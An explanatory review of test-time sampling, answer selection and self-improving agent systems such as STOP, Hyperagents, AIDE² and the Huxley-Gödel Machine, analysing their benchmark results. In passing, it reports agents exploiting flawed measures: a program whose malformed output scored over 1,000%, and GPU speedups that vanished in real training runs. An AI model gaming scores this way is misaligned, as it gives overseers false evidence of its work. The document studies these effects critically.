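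They also penalized wrong answers. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct answer, all four models did best with five attempts or fewer, even though computation carried no penalty. In Iyengar's formula, the score never falls as attempts increase, because submitting nothing and submitting a wrong answer both count as failures. More sampling can therefore raise accuracy while making an agent less useful to people who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

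The limit also means that sampling can't always replace a better model. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, unlimited sampling can't make it as accurate as a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy even with unlimited sampling.

A selector may need to change when the agent improves, because a stronger model's mistakes, though fewer, are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the standard tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

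This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 87%, and every correct program passes. With the acceptance rates above, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it produces far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is much more likely to pass.

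### The gap between generating and verifying

Selection can help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku puzzle requires searching for numbers that fit, for example, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Whether a language model can exploit this depends on the model and the task.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models judge their own answers and measured the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 was right 8.8% of the time, and keeping only the answers it approved raised this by 17.0 percentage points. For three smaller versions, the change was less than 0.1 points. The smaller models couldn't check grids reliably enough to benefit from this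 selection, even though checking a grid is simple in principle.

On trivia questions, the gap was under one point even for the largest model. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, so its own judgement adds almost nothing.

Song and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the answers and the model that checked them. A stronger checker widened the gap, but with the same checker, a stronger writer narrowed it because the writer's mistakes were harder to detect. When the researchers repeatedly retrained models on the models' own approved answers to grade-school maths problems, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds. Accuracy with few attempts rose, but coverage with many attempts fell because retraining had reduced the variety of answers that made selection useful.

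Other researchers use similar names for the difference between coverage and the score an agent achieves, which is a shortfall rather than a gain. In the first example with $q = 0.6$, the score with selection is 0.20 above that of a single attempt and 0.33 below coverage.

#### From the 2024 experiments to current agents

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the shortfall can be. On MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The best score from majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't benefit from rare correct answers, because they don't change which answer is most common.

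To check whether high coverage came from the model sometimes guessing the right number, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier maths problems. Over 90% contained valid reasoning, so a better selector would have sound reasoning to detect.

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real software problems, an agent solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Five attempts with the inexpensive model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6%, compared with 26.7% for one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price. However, the benchmark's own tests were used to identify the successful attempts. An agent fixing a new bug rarely has such tests, so these figures measure coverage, the share of problems with at least one successful attempt, rather than what the agent would achieve alone.

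More recently, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found the same shortfall in agents. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, they tested ten models on coding, search, reasoning and tool use. With more attempts, the agents solved more tasks at least once, but they couldn't reliably identify the correct attempts. As a single attempt got longer, accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and the agents failed some tasks they had solved in shorter attempts.

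A good selector can recover part of the loss. *SWE-World* compared three selectors on attempts by the same agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Selector | One attempt | Best choice from eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-Verifier-14B | 55.0% | 59.4% |
| OpenHands-32B-Verifier | 55.0% | 59.6% |
| The project's own selector | 55.0% | 68.2% |

These figures, from *SWE-World* (2026), match the pattern of the worked example. The best selector's advantage grows from zero with one attempt to nearly nine points with eight. This selector predicts a detailed test report for each patch before judging it. Its results kept improving up to eight attempts, while one of the other selectors levelled off at about five.

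Poor selection can limit an agent's results even when it has only two attempts to choose from. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that retry a failed task once and then choose which attempt to submit. It concludes that the remaining room for improvement is in choosing the better attempt, not in generating more.

A selector that works on one kind of task may do badly on another. Iyengar found that a combined score from many judges and reward models picked correct answers on 86% to 93% of the MATH problems, compared with roughly 81% for the judges alone. On GPQA the figure was only about 43%, lower than for selection with a single judge call. Selectors also fail in different ways. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes selectors that are accurate but rarely act from cautious ones that do little harm but miss many correct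 answers. Knowing which problem an agent has would help an improver decide what to change.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents face a further difficulty because their attempts can change the outside world. A coding agent can restore the original files and try again, but an agent can't always undo a sent email or a ticket purchase, so it may have to compare possible actions before taking one.

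### Sampling new versions

A self-improving system can also sample new versions of itself. The improver writes several children of the same parent, and the search keeps the best. This takes extra compute only during the search, and the chosen version affects every later task. Sampling answers takes extra compute on every task, and the rejected attempts usually don't help with later ones. Selecting a version is also easier than selecting an answer, because the search can score each version on benchmark tasks with known answers.

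Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one child scores at most $x$. The best of $n$ independent children scores at most $x$ only if all of them do, so that chance is $F(x)^n$. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

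| Number of children (n) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum ($m_n$) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Rong He found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits added a mean of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. With that spread, the best of ten edits would add about 12 points and the best of 100 about 19. Some of that gain would disappear on retesting, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one.

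Under the formula, raising the average edit by one point adds one point however many children the search tests. The gain from raising the standard deviation by one point grows with the number of children, from nothing with one child to 1.5 points with ten and 2.5 with 100. Sampling therefore makes variety valuable, as long as the search can recognise good results.

Suppose another improver makes bolder edits that lower the score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 9 points. With one edit, it does 2.1 points worse on average than the original improver. With ten edits, its best raises the score by an average of 12.8 points, compared with 12.2 for the original. With 100 edits, its best is 2.4 points better than the original's. If we tested each improver on only one edit, we would choose the original, even though the bolder one is better for a large search.

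The benefit of adding children per parent shrinks quickly, so it often helps to build on the best child sooner. Testing 20 edits on one parent gives an expected gain of 14.5 points. Testing them in four rounds of five edits, each starting from the best child of the previous round, would give 37.9 points. This assumes that scores are accurate and that edits stay equally useful at every stage. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average gain fell in later generations, so the real advantage would be smaller.

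Children of one parent may also be similar, especially if the same model writes them from the same prompt, and sampling ten near-identical edits is worth little more than sampling one.

### Saved skills and tools

Sampling gives an agent more attempts at a task but doesn't change its ability on each one. A saved skill or tool can raise that ability on later tasks. The agent only has to write it once, and saves effort overall if it uses it enough. For example, a script that takes 30 steps to write and saves 4 steps per use produces a net saving by its eighth use.

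An early example is Voyager, an agent for playing Minecraft that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It writes small programs for tasks such as making a tool, stores those that work, and can call them from new programs. In a test without this skill library, the agent's discovery of new items tended to level off in the later stages, as one would expect if later skills depended on earlier ones. But the test removed the whole library, so it can't show which skills mattered, or how much of the benefit came from combining skills rather than from not having to rewrite them.

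Live-SWE-agent, a newer coding agent, makes tools while it is still working on a software problem, so it can fit them to the project and use them immediately. According to Zhou and colleagues, early adoption makes use of fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader tests but delays any benefit. They also warn that an agent can draw too general a lesson from one successful repair.

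As a library grows, choosing from it also becomes harder. Li and colleagues compared agents that had only the tools for one kind of task with agents that had to choose from a shared pool of tools for every kind. With the shared pool, GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 48.4% to 45.0%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. The researchers attribute gains of this kind to tools meant for other tasks, such as one that searches a catalogue of AI models directly.

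People supplied the tools in that experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about libraries that agents write themselves. But a larger library is more likely to contain a useful tool, just as a larger set of samples is more likely to include a correct answer. In both cases, the agent benefits only if it picks the right one.

Skills and sampling can also make each other more valuable. Suppose a new tool raises an agent's chance of success on a hard task from 0.05 to 0.15. The gain is 0.10 with one attempt, but about 0.20 with five attempts and a selector with $q = 0.6$. Some tools also improve selection. For example, a test-running tool could help an agent revise a patch and choose between several.

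## Can a system get better at improving itself?

Some of the tools that help an agent with its tasks can also help it write its next version. Task scores alone can't show whether they have, so researchers also compare improvers directly, as in the MetaRSI experiment. Three other projects have made such comparisons since 2023.

### An improver applied to its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that improves other programs. It asks a language model for several better versions of a program and returns the one with the highest score. Given a scoring function $u$, a starting program $s$ and a language model $L$, the improver $I$ produces a new program

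$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

The improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code if there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L)).$$

In each round, the current improver receives its own code and this scoring function, and writes its successor:

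$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The language model stays the same throughout.

The main task was a puzzle about ten-bit strings. Each string's label depends on whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and a few labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule and label new strings. The improver's score is the accuracy of the programs it writes.

With GPT-4 as the base model, average accuracy on unseen puzzles started at 61% and rose over the first few rounds. It fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. The starting score was a poor guide to which model could improve its own improver. GPT-3.5 started higher than GPT-4, at 65%, partly because GPT-4 tended to write complicated programs that ran out of time.

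GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible changes but implemented them badly. In some runs, it wrote an improver that replaced random pieces of text in a program's lines. Short puzzle programs often still worked after this, but the improver's own longer code did not. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a damaged improver has to write its own replacement, and the damage can build up from round to round.

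GPT-4 mostly wrote new rules for sampling and selection. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and tries to extend each. Other improvers combined parts of different programs, worked on one function at a time, or accepted fewer worse versions as the search went on. These rules are plausible enabling capabilities, because an improver that searches better can use the same method to write the next improver. But programmers already knew most of them, and Zelikman and colleagues did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

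The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds on the bit puzzle, on five other tasks without changing it further.

| Task | Starting program | After the first improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between strings in a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
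| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five tasks, so its advantage was not limited to one puzzle. But this shows only that it was better at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that such an improver is not necessarily better at improving itself. They could have tested this by giving both improvers the same improver code to rewrite and comparing the results.

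More thorough search also finds more mistakes in the scoring. One program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scorer reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

### Hyperagents

STOP's improver writes programs and is itself a program, so the skill it practises is close to the one it needs to improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the same overlap, and its agents can't change the instructions that o1 uses to suggest improvements. *Hyperagents* describes a system without either restriction. It puts the task agent and the improver in one editable program, called a hyperagent, so the improver can also rewrite how it decides what to change.

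The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the response. Its improver has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The improver receives the code, the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change any part of the code. The system keeps an archive of versions. In the main experiments, it cannot edit the base model or the rules for scoring versions and choosing parents.

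On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set of exercises. The researchers then ran it on two tasks less similar to self-editing. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

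The table gives the median test score of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
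| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The zeros in the paper-review column are misleading. The initial agent scored zero because it gave its answers in a format the scorer couldn't read. The underlying model could probably have got many of the answers right. Figures in the system's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers it practised on, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could therefore have come from fixing the format, with perhaps 0.2 from better judgement.

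The robotics results are more informative because the initial agent sometimes wrote a reward function that worked. There, the fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain (0.153 of 0.312). Similarly, more than half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain did not require the improver to change.

The full system also had higher medians than the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to each task, but neither difference was statistically significant. Letting the system edit its improver did about as well as having people write new instructions for each task, which is useful because it removes the need for that manual work.

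### Measuring the improver on its own

In these runs, the task agent and the improver changed together. To measure the improver separately, the researchers introduced a metric called imp@k, the gain in test score that an improver achieves when it may generate up to $k$ new versions. They start with a task agent $A$ and an improver $M$. The improver may edit $A$ and any of its descendants, but $M$ itself doesn't change. If $A^*$ is the new version with the best score on a separate validation set, then

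$$\text{imp@}k = f_{\text{test}}(A^*) - f_{\text{test}}(A).$$

For example, if the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test and the chosen version scores 0.45, imp@k is 0.25. Because the improver is fixed, it can't gain from rewriting itself during the measurement. The version is chosen on one set of tasks and scored on another, so a lucky validation score won't count as a gain. But the result depends on the starting agent as well as the improver, since an agent that already scores 0.90 can gain at most 0.10.

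#### Moving an improver to a new subject

The researchers used imp@50 to test whether improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics would help with mathematics. The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad problems, and the score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs, choosing one whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations, and transferred its task agent, its improver, or both.

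| What the researchers transferred | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Because the experiment includes all four combinations, we can apply the interaction formula from the evolution experiments. It gives $0.630 - 0.620 - 0.100 + 0.0 = -0.09$, so there is no sign that the transferred improver needed the task agent it had developed with. Agents transferred from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had done well on the original tasks, but their imp@50 was 0.0, so that success did not make them better at improving other agents.

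This is good evidence that the improvers had got better at something that carries over between subjects, but the skill may be narrow. The initial mathematics grader also scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an improver from the earlier runs had already dealt with this problem in paper review. It might mainly have learned to check that answers are in the right format, which would produce a large gain here and very little on a task agent that already worked.

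Repeating the four-way comparison with a task agent that gives readable answers would help separate these explanations. The closest result comes from a run that combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, its test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller than 0.630, although a good grader has less room to improve. Without the same run using the initial improver, we can't tell how much the transfer contributed.

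### The performance tracker and the memory

*Hyperagents* attributes the transfer to general features that the improvers had added to their own code, such as a performance tracker and a persistent memory.

The performance tracker saves each version's score in a file, along with the task and the time. It also estimates whether the system is improving by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. An improver can then notice that its recent changes aren't working, which is hard to see from single noisy scores.

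The memory stores conclusions and plans as well as scores. In one run, the improver recorded that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of them. Version 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but much more balanced. The improver recommended combining the strengths of the two. It later recorded that accuracy had fallen to 52% because version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejection and set a target of 62% to 64%.

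Both features fit the definition of an enabling capability because they give the improver information it can use to choose later changes, even though neither can review a paper or grade a proof. A short note may work better than the full record, since El and colleagues found that an improver can do worse when its prompt contains every earlier design.

A memory can also preserve mistakes. If an improver records a lucky result as a lesson, every later version may act on it. The system tests each version on at most 100 practice papers, so chance alone can easily change its measured accuracy by about five percentage points. The two-point difference between versions 55 and 64 is therefore weak evidence that either is more accurate, although the difference in how many papers they accepted is probably real.

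The evidence that these features caused the transfer is qualitative, since it comes from inspecting the code and notes. A stronger test would be to remove only the memory from a transferred improver and measure imp@50 again. If it stayed near 0.620, the memory would not have been important for this task.

### A faster start with a similar finish

The researchers also tested whether the advantage lasts when the improver can keep changing. They ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, starting from either the initial hyperagent or the transferred ones. The transferred systems improved faster early on, but the final scores of 0.640 (0.550–0.720) with transfer and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) without it were not statistically significantly different.

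A system that starts faster may have a fixed head start or may improve at a higher rate. Suppose a system without transfer needs 40, 80 and 120 rounds to reach scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Score reached | Without transfer | With a 30-round head start | With an improver twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
| 0.4 | 80 rounds | 50 rounds | 40 rounds |
| 0.6 | 120 rounds | 90 rounds | 60 rounds |

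The system with a head start reaches any given score 30 rounds sooner than the baseline, while the faster improver's lead over the baseline grows as the score rises. If scores then level off at about 0.65, all three systems finish with nearly the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to compare how many rounds each takes to reach several different scores.

The systems might have converged for at least two reasons. The base model may have been close to its limit on grading mathematics, since even the run that started from ProofAutoGrader reached only 0.700. The system without transfer could also rewrite its own improver, so it may have developed similar tools during the 200 rounds. In that case, the transfer saved the work of inventing those tools again, which is valuable but doesn't make later progress faster.

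The result also doesn't rule out a lasting advantage, because with five pairs of runs, the exact form of the significance test can give $p < 0.05$ only if one method does better in all five.

*Hyperagents* describes the gains as compounding across runs, which is fair if it means that later work builds on earlier work. The revised paper of November 2026 explicitly says that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, which reported on an earlier version, went further than the experiments in suggesting that the method "could open the door to self-accelerating AI".

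### AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco AI announced AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites another. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) called it the first real evidence of self-improving AI. Weco published its full report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in September.

The task agent in AIDE² is a research agent. It receives code and a measurable goal, such as making a trained model more accurate, and tries a series of edits until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The improver rewrites the task agent's own code. In the main run, the improver was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the task agent used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

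The same improver made every edit during this run, and each successful rewrite of the agent became the code that the improver edited next. The run therefore shows how far a fixed improver can get. Only a separate experiment tested whether the new agent was a better improver.

#### What the hidden tests showed

The task agents could see one set of scores while they worked, but Weco graded their final answers on hidden data. A rewrite replaced the current best agent only if it got a higher average grade across all the tasks. About a quarter of the rewrites that Weco graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the visible scores, so grading on hidden data kept Weco from accepting many apparent gains.

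Over eight days, the improver proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-designed agent. Two other runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

The number of new records is weak evidence of steady improvement. Suppose all 100 grades, including the first, were random draws from the same distribution. The $i$-th grade would be the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of new records after the first grade would be

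$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2.$$

The three runs averaged 4.3. Seven is more than we would expect from chance alone, but not by much. Part of the rise may also have come from a scoring fix. One task's hidden scoring script failed on every test case if any case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this.

Tests on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection are much stronger evidence. The table shows scores, with standard errors, for the initial agent, the best agents after 47 and 85 steps, and the human-designed agent.

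| Benchmark | Initial | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

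The agents clearly improved, and the gains carried over to weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used for selection. The final agent was clearly better than the human-designed one on ALE-Bench. It also had a large lead over that agent on weather forecasting, but this came from only three runs of one task. The two agents were about equal on the other benchmarks.

Most of the gains came early. Five of the seven successful rewrites had occurred by step 47, and after that only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved. The rate of improvement showed no sign of rising, and there was little reason to expect it to, because the improver was fixed.

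The agents also became less likely to exploit a flawed measure, although nobody had selected them for this. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, then tested the results inside real training runs. Most of the speedup disappeared, or the program crashed, in 55% of cases for the initial agent and 32% for the final one.

#### What the improver changed

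The initial agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours the ones that have worked best. Every five steps, it also takes its best attempt and continues it with a different strategy.

Another change lets the agent do more with its budget. The initial agent put its entire history into each prompt, so every step used more of the budget than the last. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. This leaves budget for more attempts, which benefits every other part of the search. If at least 15% of its attempts contain errors, the agent also adds up to three recent error messages to its prompts as a reminder.

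Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which changes caused the gains. At least one, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing an attempt with a lucky score, had no effect. When the researchers replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which attempt was chosen.

How much the changes helped also depended on the base model. On ALE-Bench, the final scaffold helped all three models the researchers tried. With it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, more than the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the initial scaffold (1796). On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold made little difference to Claude Fable 5.

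#### Was the new agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They gave the agent from step 47 the job of improver and compared it with the human-designed agent that had produced it. Both improvers worked on the same starting agent, in three runs of 50 steps each.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The new improver got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed one, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show that it was faster. Any early advantage had disappeared by the end, as with the transferred hyperagents. Both averages are also close to the main run's 0.778, so there may be little room for any improver to do better on these tasks with this base model and budget.

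The human-designed agent is a demanding baseline. If the new agent had clearly beaten it, the system would have produced a better improver than the one it started with, and Weco would have had a reason to let the new agent take over. A draw doesn't show that the new agent was no better at improving other agents than the initial agent, because the initial agent might have been much worse than the human-designed one. In that case, the run raised this ability to the level of a product that took people two years to build. Testing the initial agent in the same role would show whether this happened, but Srikanth and colleagues say that cost already kept them from repeating their existing comparison enough times.

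## Can the versions with the best descendants be picked in advance?

Measuring an improver by the versions it produces, as imp@k does, takes many tests. A search rarely has such results when choosing its next parent, so it usually relies on benchmark scores. Suppose version A solves 50% of the test problems and version B solves 40%. A greedy search, which always edits the best version so far, picks A. Its two children score 42% and 40%, so A is still the best version and the search edits it again. If it had edited B, the children would have scored 48% and 55%. B is the better parent, but the greedy search doesn't pick it because B's own score is lower.

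A version's descendant potential is how good the versions derived from it will be, as distinct from its own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call this metaproductivity in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. One agent in their experiments gained a routine for refining its own edits in several passes, which could improve every later child even if it did little for the agent's own score.

### How well a score predicts descendants

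In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. In a family tree of agents, A's clade is A, its children, their children and so on. Let $U(a')$ be the success rate of version $a'$, and $C(a)$ the clade of version $a$ when the budget runs out. If the search can recognise its best version, the clade metaproductivity of $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right],$$

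the expected score of the best version in the clade. The expectation covers all the ways the rest of the search could go, so it depends on the remaining budget and the search's rules as well as on the version. The same version may have great potential with 100 edits left and very little with one.

Wang and colleagues took finished family trees and compared each version's score with the best score among its descendants. They did this for two earlier systems that choose parents largely by score, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always edits its best version. They then tested their own method, which bases its predictions on the results of a version's descendants. The table shows correlations weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction, with unweighted ones in brackets.

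| What makes the prediction | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Descendants' results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

A correlation of 0.44 means that scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the best descendant's score, and 0.27 means about 7%. A version's benchmark score therefore helps predict how well its best descendant will score, but a search that relies on it will often choose badly.

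For the last row, Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, because using that descendant to predict its own score would be circular. The remaining branches were still better predictors than the scores, although the unweighted advantage on SWE-bench was small.

This test works only for versions with at least two branches of descendants, which means the search had already chosen them as parents at least twice. The data points also overlap, because a version and its parent often have the same best descendant. The correlations are therefore less certain than they would be with the same number of independent data points.

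### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a version's potential by pooling the test results of its whole clade. If the versions in the clade have passed $S_a$ tests and failed $F_a$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{S_a}{S_a + F_a}.$$

Suppose a search has produced both pairs of children in the example and run 100 tests on each of the six versions. A's clade has passed 132 of 300 tests, or 44%, and B's has passed 143, or 48%. The estimate is higher for B, although A itself has the higher score.

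Earlier systems test each child on a batch of tasks as soon as they have made it, even if it fails the first nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides at every step whether to make another child or run one more task on an existing version:

1. Let $N$ be the number of tests so far. If the tree has no more than $N^{0.6}$ versions, the system makes a new child. Otherwise, it runs a test. This allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
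2. To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each version from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\tau(1+S_a), \tau(1+F_a))$. The version with the highest draw edits itself to produce the child.
3. To choose a version to test, the system makes similar draws using only each version's own results. It runs one task on the winner and adds the result to the clade totals of that version and all its ancestors.
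4. When the budget runs out, the system ranks versions by a fixed percentile of the distribution for their own results. A low percentile penalises versions that have had few tests.

Choosing by random draws in this way is called Thompson sampling. The Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the results so far. After only a few tests the distribution is wide, so a version with a poor start sometimes gets a high draw and another chance. The distribution narrows as results accumulate. The factor $\tau$, which is the total budget divided by what remains, narrows it further towards the end of the run, when there is less time to benefit from exploring.

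With $\tau = 1$, B's draw would beat A's about 82% of the time. But the child that scored 55% also gets a draw, which would usually beat both. A search that had already tested this child would probably choose it whether it used clade results or individual scores. Pooling results across a clade matters more when each version has had only a few tests, because the results of its relatives make the estimate steadier.

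When versions are tested one task at a time and many tests run in parallel, easy tasks finish sooner, so versions with few results look better than they are. Wang and colleagues saw many versions succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests per version, but a run with 800 tests and 55 versions averages only about 15 tests per version.

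#### The link to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is worth making, with all later changes taken into account. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the exact clade metaproductivity of every version could act as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test runs or what happened before it.
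- The budget is finite and known, and each self-edit uses exactly one unit of it.
- Proofs use none of the budget, and the machine has full knowledge of its utility function.

In this model, the Gödel machine holds only a parent and its newest child. At each step it keeps one of them as the next parent, and at the end it returns one of the last two versions. It can't go back to earlier versions, so the final agent must come from the clade of the version it keeps. The expected final score from keeping a version is therefore that version's clade metaproductivity, so the best choice is to keep the version with the higher value.

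The theorem shows why a search should estimate descendant potential, but it assumes knowledge that a real search lacks. It also doesn't establish how close the pooled success rate comes to the exact value. The pooled rate averages results from versions that already exist, whereas clade metaproductivity concerns the best version that will exist. The Huxley-Gödel Machine narrows this gap by testing strong versions more often, which gives their results more weight. The proof doesn't directly cover the machine's choices, because the machine keeps an archive and can return to any version.

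#### Results and savings

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same first agent, the same base models and 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped early | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

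The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the CPU time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues expected a saving because their system runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a batch to finish. This saving isn't evidence that clade results are a better guide to choosing parents.

The higher scores could be such evidence, but on SWE-bench the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60. The two systems also allocate tests differently. Running the Huxley-Gödel Machine with individual scores instead of clade results would isolate the effect of the estimate.

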